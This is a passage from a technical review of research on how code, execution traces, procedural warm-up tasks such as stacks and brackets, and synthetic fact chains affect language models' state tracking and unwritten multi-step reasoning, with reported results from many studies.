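Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models do avoid step-by-step updating here. In Code Llama 13B, they used probes to try to read the location of every object from the hidden state at the last word before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Separate probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). The model apparently keeps no running record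 of all the boxes. It collects the facts about one box when the question names it, and it handles the relevant operations in parallel.

When Code Llama reads "Remove the cup from Box 2", the hidden state at "cup" gains a signal that the object is gone. This signal later makes the model less likely to name the cup as the content of any box, including boxes the operation never touched. This mechanism gives correct answers in the standard task, where each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and measured how often models wrongly left out the object.

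| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the signal in the cases where Code Llama had failed brought back the missing object in 66% of cases in the first situation, 73% in the second and 24% in the third, so the signal causes many of the errors. In the third situation the model must also get the order of the operations right, which erasing the signal cannot fix.

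These failures count against the idea that code teaches models to track variables accurately. Code Llama 13B is one of the models that clearly gained from extra code, and in a program, removing an item from one list does not change the others. The extra code may instead have made the model better at finding relevant facts. That would fit earlier work, mentioned by Drożdż and Heilbron, in which fine-tuning strengthened tracking circuits that the base model already had. Tang and colleagues did not run the same analysis on Llama 2 13B, which would be needed to find out what the code changed.

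### Training on execution traces

Ordinary source code seldom shows the values of variables, but developers can add them with execution traces, which record a program's variables as it runs. For a program that sets x to 3 and then adds 4, the trace shows x as 3 after the first line and 7 after the second. *CodeAlchemy* includes 1.3 million programs with traces in 14 languages.

*CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes the largest published test, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), it was the first open-weight model trained on Python traces at large scale during mid-training. The traces came from competition solutions, software repositories and more than 120 million functions.

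The team tested the traces on 8-billion-parameter models, which had 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 trillion of mid-training. With traces in the mid-training data, accuracy at predicting a function's output on CruxEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at finding an input that gives a stated output rose less, from 45.8% to 51.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, the score after fine-tuning was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. The models that were better at predicting what code does were therefore no better even at repairing code. Adding records of an agent working on software tasks did raise the score, to 22.1%.

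Execution traces mainly teach models to track state in writing. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outputs of programs. It scored 49.3% on CruxEval output prediction when trained to answer directly, and 79.7% when trained to write down the variables that changed at each line. They also trained a model to predict variables up to ten lines ahead, which requires working out the intermediate steps without writing them down. Its accuracy on variables averaged 66.8%, compared with 97.7% for a model that predicted one line at a time.

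The Code World Model's long simulations also depend on writing out intermediate values. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave it programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote down a wrong next line of the program and continued from it. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Because the previous values are already written out, the length of the run doesn't measure unwritten reasoning.

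Gains outside programming have been small. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added traces to a code fine-tuning mixture, and the best trace format raised accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 66.3% to 67.5%. That gain is about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and other trace formats gave no gain or a slight loss. Even for programming, *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) found that fine-tuning without traces gave the best results in seven of nine comparisons.

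The wording of the traces seems to matter more than the information in them. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 15,000 examples and tested it on mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Training on raw traces lowered its average score from 56.7% to 36.4%, while training on traces that a larger model had rewritten as ordinary explanations raised it to 58.5%. Raw traces probably hurt mainly the way the model answered, since its score fell from 59.5% to 3.1% on one mathematics test but by less than 2 points on another, MATH500.

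Explanations that the larger model wrote without traces gave an average of 56.9%, so basing them on real program runs added 1.6 points. The largest single gain, about 6 points on the multi-step tasks of BBH, was almost the same with or without traces, which suggests it came from imitating the larger model's explanations. Meta's team also had a language model rewrite 75 million traces as prose, hoping this would help with other kinds of reasoning, but the team compared models with and without traces only on programming tests.

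## Brief training on formal languages and simple algorithms before ordinary text

Code also contains English, facts and formatting, so comparing models trained with and without it cannot isolate the effect of program logic. A procedural warm-up, also called pre-pretraining or procedural pretraining, avoids much of this problem. Researchers write a short program that generates sequences of meaningless symbols by a fixed rule, briefly train a new network on these sequences, and then pretrain it on ordinary text. Because the sequences contain no words or facts, any later advantage over a network that started text pretraining from random weights cannot come from extra knowledge.

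### A stack and a queue

One such rule simulates a stack, a memory in which the last symbol to go in is the first to come out. Each sequence lists random push and pop operations and then gives the final contents of the memory. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) compared the stack with a queue, which uses the same operations but removes the oldest symbol first.

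| Operation | Stack | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| push A | A | A |
| push B | A, B | A, B |
| pop | A | B |
| push C | A, C | B, C |

Training counts only the errors in the final contents, because the operations themselves are random and nobody could predict them.

The two tasks look almost identical but require different computations. A model only has to count to solve the queue task, because after three pushes and one pop, the two most recently pushed symbols remain, whatever the order of the operations. The stack's contents also depend on when the pop happens. If A, B and C are pushed in that order before the pop, the stack contains A and B, while the queue contains B and C. To get the stack right, a model has to match each pop with the push it cancels, much as a reader matches a closing bracket with its opening one.

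After the warm-up, researchers often replace the network's input embeddings and output layer, which depend on its vocabulary, because the warm-up symbols have no counterpart in English. They keep the layers in between.

### Retrieval after training on brackets

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first studied tiny two-layer models. In their retrieval test, each prompt contained 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeated one of the markers, and the model had to give the matching value. Averaged over ten random seeds, models trained only on this task reached 11.3% accuracy, while models first trained on correctly nested brackets reached 98.3%.

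The effect depended heavily on the combination of warm-up and task. The same bracket training lowered accuracy on addition with reversed digits from 76.4% to 35.7%. A warm-up on a cellular automaton (a row of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step) raised accuracy on this task to about 91% but did not improve retrieval.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that the gains did not come merely from familiarity with the symbols or from the sizes of the trained weights. When they shuffled the symbols within each warm-up sequence, which destroyed the rule but kept the symbols, retrieval accuracy was 10.3%. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, the benefit disappeared on every task except sorting, where part of it remained.

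To find which layers carried the benefit, they kept only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers from the warm-up and reset the rest to random values. The table gives retrieval accuracy in percent.

| Warm-up | All layers kept | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
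| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |

After the last three warm-ups, the attention layers contained something very useful for retrieval, but the feed-forward layers interfered with it. By contrast, the bracket result, the best-known gain in the paper, apparently depends on both sets of layers working together, since neither was enough alone.

Jiang and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style models on real corpora. A warm-up of 2.1 million tokens, equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the later training data, was enough to lower prediction loss on web text, Python files with comments and generated mathematics problems. Models given a warm-up needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code and 86% of the mathematics (the last with 10.4 million warm-up tokens) to match the loss of models trained on all of it without a warm-up. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and more training data, the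 figures were 66% for web text and 75% for code.

The useful layers also differed between corpora. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, and keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best for natural language. For commented code and mathematics problems, which mix words with formal notation, keeping both generally worked best.

### Larger models and an ordinary-text control

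An early advantage like this might disappear in larger models or after longer training. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of pretraining. Their warm-up lasted 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, which is 5% of their standard training run and 1% of the longest. The main warm-up task was a formal language of interleaved brackets, in which pairs may cross. Control models spent the same 500 steps on ordinary text.

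Averaged over four training mixtures, the bracket warm-up raised the mean score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The changes in the control models were −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points, so a few hundred extra training steps do not explain the gain. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most configurations only once, but they repeated one at 3 billion parameters with three seeds and found gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The average gain fell to 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters, possibly in part because these models had seen fewer tokens per parameter.

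Yamaguchi and colleagues report that a warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters. In two runs on Marin, one of the open mixtures, the model with a warm-up averaged 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, and the model without one averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. On C4, a collection of cleaned web text, the warmed-up model also led at every checkpoint up to 100 billion tokens, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. But it never matched the other model's score at the next checkpoint, so a saving of this size appeared only on Marin.

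Yamaguchi and colleagues also asked whether code and mathematics make the warm-up unnecessary. If they taught the same thing as brackets, the brackets should help less in mixtures that contain more code and mathematics. These are the gains at 3 billion parameters for different versions of Marin.

| Training mixture | Gain from the warm-up, in points |
|---|---|
| Marin as published (92.6% web text, 6.1% code, 1.3% mathematics) | 1.9 |
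| Mathematics raised to 17.0%, web text cut to 76.9% | 2.0 |
| Marin's web text only | 1.5 |
| A different, educational web collection only | 1.0 |
| No web text (82% code, 18% mathematics) | 0.2 |

Increasing the mathematics thirteenfold did not change the gain from the warm-up, and the gain was no larger without any code than with 6.1% code. Only removing the web text nearly eliminated the gain. This could be because a very large amount of code makes the warm-up redundant, or because a model trained on so little prose does too badly on English benchmarks for a difference to show. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it never tested a larger share of code alongside a substantial amount of web text.

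The lack of improvement on the OLMo3 mixture is unexplained. The warm-up lowered the average by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and did not change it at 3 billion, even though OLMo3 has the same share of web text as the mathematics-heavy version of Marin, where the gain was 2.0 points.

### Retrieval or grammar

Michael Hu and co-workers (2025) attributed the benefit of bracket training to grammar. Sentences contain phrases within phrases, so practice with nested structure might prepare a network for syntax. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) report in *PRECOCIAL* that bracket training in Hu's experiments saved 33% of the training tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters.

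Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for the grammatical explanation. They used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The warm-up raised the average BLiMP score in nine of 12 combinations of model size and mixture, but only one of these gains exceeded its variation between checkpoints. On a test in which a text repeats a list of nouns, the warm-up lowered prediction loss in all 12 combinations, and seven of these reductions exceeded their variation between checkpoints. The benchmark gains were also largest where the answer depends on an earlier passage.

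They concluded that the warm-up teaches long-range retrieval, the ability to find and reuse something from much earlier in the text. Results from three other warm-up tasks seemed consistent with this. Two of them, a second bracket language and a neural cellular automaton whose update rule is a small random network, require a model to look up particular earlier positions, and they raised the benchmark average by 0.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. The third, removing duplicates, requires only a record of which symbols have appeared, and it lowered the average by 7.2 points.

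This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The noun-list score is the loss over the whole text, including the first list and the words around it, so it can improve without better retrieval. In one of the three repeated runs, the benchmarks improved by the usual 1.9 points while the noun-list score got slightly worse. The models trained on duplicate removal also varied greatly between checkpoints, which suggests unstable training as much as a missing skill.

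### Chains of dependent facts

Shinnick and three other researchers from *Procedural Pretraining* tested a task closer to multi-step reasoning. They first trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters on a stack task, using about 1% as many tokens as in pretraining. They then pretrained the models on educational web text and fine-tuned them on questions that require several facts. The prompt supplied the relevant passages, and the models answered without writing any intermediate reasoning.

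The largest gain was on MuSiQue, whose questions each combine two to four linked steps. The 135-million-parameter models had an F1 score of 41.99 with the warm-up and 38.10 without it, a difference of 3.9 points. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains on two similar tests, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, were 2.2 and 0.9 points. These results are averages over nine runs, from three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds. The larger models, which had only one pretraining seed, improved on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

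The improvement was concentrated in questions where one answer is needed to find the next. For example, answering "In which country was the director of this film born?" requires first identifying the director. In all three tests, models with the warm-up did better on every category made up mostly of such questions. They showed no consistent gain on questions that combine or compare separate facts, such as which of two films came out first.

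Compared with training without the warm-up, prediction loss on ordinary text was about the same at 135 million parameters and slightly worse at 360 million. A developer who chose training data by loss alone would therefore have rejected the stack or missed its benefit.

On all three tests, models with a queue warm-up did worse than models with no warm-up, although their loss on ordinary text was similar. In another variant, the model tracked a stack but listed its contents in random order. This kept most of the benefit on two of the tests and less of it on MuSiQue. The benefit thus came mainly from working out which symbols remained, and to a smaller degree from recovering their order. Because a queue requires only counting and copying, the comparison suggests that matching operations across a sequence is the useful part. Shinnick and colleagues did not examine the network's internal mechanism,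 so this remains an inference from the tasks.

For a more controlled test they used DEPO, a synthetic task by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu. In each problem, ten symbols form a loop, and the links between neighbours are listed in random order. The model is given a starting symbol and a number of steps, and must name the symbol that many steps along the loop. If the links include c → d, a → b and b → c, the symbol three steps after a is d. The model has to produce d at once, so it must follow the links in its hidden states or find a shortcut that gives the same answer.

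Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned small four-layer models on questions of one to four steps. By the end, models with a stack warm-up were almost perfect at every length, while models pretrained only on language could not answer four-step questions reliably. The warm-up had slightly raised the first group's loss on ordinary text. Both groups had the same amount of fine-tuning, so the result shows that the warmed-up models learned faster. The language-only models might have caught up with more fine-tuning.

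They also tested whether training on the stack helped only by giving the weights a better scale. On DEPO, random weights with the same average size and spread helped a little, and so did the trained weights in shuffled order. Both did much worse than the intact weights, especially on long chains.

### The same data, given later

Shinnick and colleagues moved the stack phase to different points in pretraining. It helped most at the start, helped less after 25%, 50% or 75% of the language data, and did not help at the end. The table gives F1 scores for the 135-million-parameter models.

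| Stack training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.10 | 41.34 | 50.37 |
| Before language | 41.99 | 43.54 | 51.24 |
| After language, best learning rate tested | 37.93 | 40.57 | 50.01 |
| After language, same learning rate as the early phase | 23.57 | 25.07 | 44.96 |

The last row is a reason to interpret this result cautiously. Late stack training at the original rate badly damaged what the models had already learned, and the lower rate may have been too low to teach them much. The experiment therefore shows that this extra phase did not work when added at the end, but it does not show that a trained model can no longer learn the skill.

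Adding three more stack phases during language training raised scores on two of the tests but lowered the MuSiQue score, compared with the initial phase alone. The initial phase still helped at every fine-tuned checkpoint, up to the full 2.7 billion language tokens. That is a short training run by current standards, and nobody has repeated the test on a large model.

### Conflicting results

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the reported savings. They reproduced an earlier experiment with a neural cellular automaton and found that the warm-up lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, by 5.4%. Then they changed only the spread of the random starting values of the model's token vectors. The model without a warm-up improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the models with and without a warm-up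 disappeared.

With well-chosen starting weights, extra warm-up training still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. When total compute was fixed, so that warm-up reduced the amount left for ordinary text, it never produced a lower loss than training only on text, even when the text-only run repeated the same 100 million tokens. In the longest run, which trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, neither interleaved brackets nor the cellular automaton improved loss or the average score on 22 benchmarks.

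Stern and colleagues' result conflicts with the gain of 1.4 points that Yamaguchi and colleagues found at 1 billion parameters. The two teams used different optimisers, benchmarks and amounts of warm-up, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. It is not yet clear which difference matters. Stern's result casts more doubt on the findings of Jiang and colleagues, who define their savings by loss, than on those of Shinnick and colleagues, who found no improvement in loss and had tuned their baseline's learning rate. Stern and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on chained questions, so no one has independently tested the claim most relevant to multi-step reasoning.

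Studies also disagree about the task of removing duplicates. Jiang and colleagues found it among the best warm-ups for real text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found it very harmful. The amount of training may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues needed only a few million tokens and found that too much practice on this task hurt later learning, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion. Gu and colleagues tried Jiang's generators on models with only 0.69 million parameters, also with a long warm-up, and got worse results than with no warm-up on three of four datasets.

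Jiang and colleagues reported that the warm-up raised accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, from 73.2% to 75.5% at 1.3 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no reliable change in grammar. In half of their comparisons, whether the warm-up appeared to help depended on whether they used the final checkpoint or the average over several checkpoints, so a single two-point difference is weak evidence.

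Interleaved brackets are the main evidence for the retrieval explanation, yet training Jiang's tiny models on them left retrieval accuracy between 7% and 19%, while training on nested brackets raised it above 90%. The models and the number of bracket types differ greatly across the studies, but it is odd that models trained on a task that supposedly teaches retrieval did so poorly on the simplest test of it.

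The three main papers therefore support related but different explanations. Jiang and colleagues propose that training on each rule builds separate, reusable mechanisms in particular layers. Yamaguchi and colleagues emphasise retrieving an earlier item, and Shinnick and colleagues emphasise using the result of one step in the next. The last two explanations overlap because following a chain of facts requires retrieval at every step. But better retrieval alone cannot explain the results, because the stack warm-up did not help with comparisons, and comparing two films also requires retrieving two dates. Jiang and colleagues' explanation fits this pattern most easily, partly because it makes the fewest predictions about which tasks will improve.

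### From formal data to ordinary code

These experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than comparisons of finished models such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, because the researchers decided which networks received the warm-up and kept the later training the same. The stack and queue tasks share their input sequences, so only the rule that determines the answer can explain why one helped and the other did harm. Together with the shuffled sequences, the shuffled weights and the repeated seeds, this is convincing evidence that formal data can change what a small network later learns to compute, at least for some tasks.

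There is also some evidence that this early training changes the network lastingly. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model of 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, and then on about 100 billion tokens of web text. After the web text, the hidden states in its middle layers still differed markedly from those of a model without the warm-up. The warmed-up model also averaged 87.4% on 17 tasks involving word forms, reading and combined operations, compared with 77.3% for the other model. That gap may be inflated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one warmed-up model had reached 80%, which would have excluded any task that only the ordinary model mastered.

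These experiments do not show that ordinary code has the same effect. A stack sequence always ends with the correct state of the memory, and the training loss depends only on that state. Source files rarely state the values of their variables, and much of the loss comes from names, comments and standard phrases. The results also depend on details that are not controlled in a code corpus. A repository contains some patterns that resemble a stack and others that resemble a queue, and their combined effect cannot be predicted from these experiments. Developers also usually mix in code throughout pretraining, whereas stack training worked best as a separate phase at the beginning.

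Stern and colleagues tested ordinary GitHub code as a warm-up. It never significantly lowered loss on natural language compared with training on text throughout, and the models began to lose their ability to predict code once training switched to web text. At the smallest compute budget, the code warm-up raised the benchmark score from 0.088 to 0.104, while a warm-up on ordinary web text raised it to 0.106.

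## Chains of steps worked out without writing them down

The stack warm-up helped small models answer questions that required chaining together facts given in the prompt. Unwritten reasoning often also depends on facts the model stored in its weights during training. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers per token, each dependent step leaves fewer layers for the steps that follow. Controlled experiments show that training data strongly affects how many steps a model can complete without writing them down, but these experiments use invented facts and artificial problems, not ordinary code.

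### A two-step question, layer by layer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon, whom the question does not name, the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced such questions through six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity it receives, and recorded the first layer at which the description named the bridge entity or the answer.

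Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. When it answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at about layer 9, at the word that completes the first step (here "Imagine"). The answer first appeared at about layer 14, at the last word of the prompt. In between, information passed from "Imagine" to the last word, mostly in the middle layers.

This order explains how a model can know both facts and still fail. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in one layer is not available in the others. Suppose the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 10, but the model does not identify Lennon until layer 15. The second lookup then fails because the computation has already passed layer 10.

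Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by taking a hidden state from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier layer in a second run, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word. But they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. The evidence on timing is also mixed. The bridge appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

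### Telling composition from shortcuts

A model can answer correctly without taking two steps. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear in the same texts, so a model might connect them without identifying Lennon. Biran and colleagues therefore also gave each model the shortened prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded the question if either produced the answer. This removed about 13% of 82,020 questions for Llama 2 13B. The check can miss cases where the training text stated the combined fact.

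Invented facts allow a stricter test, because researchers control which facts ever appear together. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained small models from scratch on such facts and then moved hidden states between questions. In the earlier example, this would mean taking the hidden state that should represent Lennon and inserting it into a question about the birthplace of the author of Hamlet. If the model then answers "Liverpool", the state works as a bridge, because the second step can use it in a new question.

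These transfers almost never worked while a model had only memorised its training questions, but began to work once it could answer new combinations. Even in the memorisation phase, a simple readout identified the bridge from the hidden state in 92.1% of cases. Finding an intermediate result in a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

### Choosing the necessary steps before writing

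An earlier experiment found a different kind of unwritten reasoning in models that do write out their calculations. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated arithmetic problems about linked quantities, such as the number of classrooms in each school and backpacks in each classroom. The sentences came in random order, and many of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. Every result was reduced to its remainder after division by 23, so individual calculations stayed easy. The training solutions included only the necessary quantities, calculated in a workable order.

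A 12-layer model trained only on problems with up to 21 operations solved 84.3% of problems with 32 operations. The test problems had different solution structures from those in training, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. It almost never calculated a quantity that the answer didn't need. To leave out unnecessary quantities, it has to trace the dependencies backwards from the question before writing, and no training text showed this search.

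A probe of the hidden states at the end of the question, before the solution began, predicted whether a given quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% on those with 32. When a model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had wrongly marked it as necessary in roughly half to five-sixths of cases, depending on the test. This suggests that the model uses the information in those hidden states, although a patching experiment would provide more direct evidence.

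Depth mattered more than size. The table gives accuracy on the 32-operation problems when the question came last.

| Layers | Approximate relative size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 27.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 82.2% |
| 12 | 1 | 84.3% |
| 16 | 1 | 88.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 87.4% |

Most of the gain came between four and eight layers. Early layers could identify necessary quantities close to the question, but quantities further back along the chain became readable only in deeper layers. Ye, Xu and colleagues caution that a single layer may perform more than one step, and that a model would need fewer layers if its training data wrote out the backward search.

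The study shows that training on concise solutions can teach a model to work out which steps it needs before it writes. Programs and textbook proofs also usually leave out the search that produced them, so they might teach something similar. But the experiment did not compare different kinds of training data, and its models were trained only on these problems.

### The data cost of each extra step

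In those problems the model wrote down every intermediate value. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) required the model to answer without writing down any steps. They invented 500 people in five groups of 100 and linked each person to others through 20 relations, such as teacher and instructor. The training text listed all these facts, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed directly by the answer. They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on this text and tested it on questions it had not seen.

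There are 100 × 20ᵏ possible k-step questions, because each step can use any of the 20 relations. The third column below shows the smallest tested number of training questions that gave more than 80% accuracy.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

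Each extra step multiplied the data requirement by about ten. Accuracy rose abruptly, from 6.3% with 1 million four-step questions to 100% with 2 million. The model was not merely memorising, since it could answer every kind of four-step question after seeing an eighth of them, as the last column shows. Yao and colleagues describe this growth in the data requirement as exponential, which is plausible but rests on three chain lengths and widely spaced amounts of data. They also did not test fewer than 20,000 two-step questions, so the requirement for two steps may be lower.

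Pretraining GPT-2 on ordinary text first did not reduce the requirement, which was still ten times the base amount for three steps and a hundred times for four.

The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the number of steps. When the relations used in the first two steps were fixed across all four-step questions, 20,000 training questions were enough. But a model could then learn those two steps as a single lookup for each of 100 people, so these questions may no longer have required four separate steps.

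Probing and patching showed that the successful four-step model found the intermediate people in order, with the first in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in deeper layers. Shallower models had trouble with longer chains. Their accuracies below are for a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, with enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
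|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k steps:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention does not depend on which person the question names, and it applies only to some sets of relations. For a model of the size they used, with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The bound therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million steps. It shows that depth must eventually grow in proportion to k, but the evidence about four steps comes from the experiments.

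Models that track rearrangements of a few objects can combine steps in parallel, so they need far fewer layers than steps. Combining steps is probably harder in this task. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, but to combine two relations, a model must represent where they lead from each of 100 people.

Starting training with two-step questions and adding longer ones in stages reduced the number of four-step questions required from 2 million to 100,000. Even counting the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was less than an eighth of the original amount. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start, with the same total training time, did not reduce the number of four-step questions required. Patching at different points in training suggested that staging helped because the model learned the first lookup in its early layers and then built later lookups on top of it.

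The trade-off is different when a model can write its steps down. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer model trained on single facts and written chains generally did best with a larger share of single facts as the chains got longer.

### Facts that never appeared in a chain

Small transformers often don't learn a method for combining facts that works on every fact they know. Ye, Yao and colleagues found that their models learned to use a new fact as the first step of a chain, but not as the second. If a fact never appeared as a second step in training, the model failed on every question that needed it there, even when it had seen the fact as a first step. This fits the layer-by-layer account, because a fact stored only in early layers is available for the first lookup but not the second.

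Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the same limit in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Their models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but almost never correctly answered questions such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the pretraining text, either as sentences or as triples of subject, relation and object. After fine-tuning on examples, the models answered new questions about two groups of people.

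| Two-step statements added | People included in the statements | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples that leave out the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Triples that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

Text that spelled out the intermediate person was not enough to teach models to answer without writing that person down. The structured format worked better than sentences, but it lowered recall of single facts about the other people to 40%. No format helped with three-step questions. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable method. The scores in the middle column may therefore partly reflect recall of combined facts from the pretraining text.

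They conclude that pretraining must include people in combined contexts before a model can reason about them in this way. A later result suggests a narrower requirement. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept 5% of their invented facts out of all two-step examples. With ordinary training, an eight-layer model scored near zero on questions that combined these facts. They then presented each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder that moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-step question. Accuracy on the same questions eventually reached 100%, although the training data still included no chain that contained those facts.

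The extra format helped only when the facts that appeared in chains were also written in it. Otherwise, the model could not transfer its method to the other facts. The model also needed some two-step examples, without which it did not learn to combine facts at all. The test was easier than Karmim's in one respect, because the held-out facts concerned people and relations that appeared in other chains. Still, the result shows that changing how facts are presented, without changing the network or adding information, can determine whether a small model combines two facts.

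Changing the network's architecture can have the same effect. In a 2024 experiment by Boshi Wang and others, cited by Venuto and Venuto, a transformer that reused the same weights at different depths could combine facts that had never appeared in chains. Reusing the weights makes the stored facts available again for the second lookup.

### Natural facts and larger models

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found the same failure in four large models, including GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on invented facts. The models learned the facts perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

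Size alone may not solve this. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on networks of facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the rest, much as "grandfather" follows from two "father" links. With long enough training, the data determined the best achievable score, and a model of limited size could reach it. Larger models could match that score but sometimes overfitted. The smallest sufficient size grew in proportion to a measure of how uncertain a search through the network is, at a rate of about 0.008 bits per parameter, far less than models can memorise per parameter. Because the measure describes a whole network, it does not give the number of steps that a model of a certain size can take.

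Results on natural facts are better, and they have improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. All the models tested were at or near chance on four-step questions. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to rely on the provider to reveal when it had occurred.

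Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that recall is a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt repeated the problem and included a table of the possible facts for each step, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of four-step questions. It therefore had enough layers for four dependent lookups when the facts were in the prompt. Facts stored in the weights are harder to chain, which is consistent with some of them being in layers that come too early.

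### From synthetic chains to ordinary code

Together with the stack warm-up, these studies show that synthetic formal data can teach a small transformer to follow two to four dependent links in its hidden states, and to identify the necessary steps of a longer solution before writing it. In the experiments with stored facts, what the models learned was often limited to the facts, positions and chain lengths in the training data. The stack warm-up is the main evidence of transfer to questions in ordinary language.

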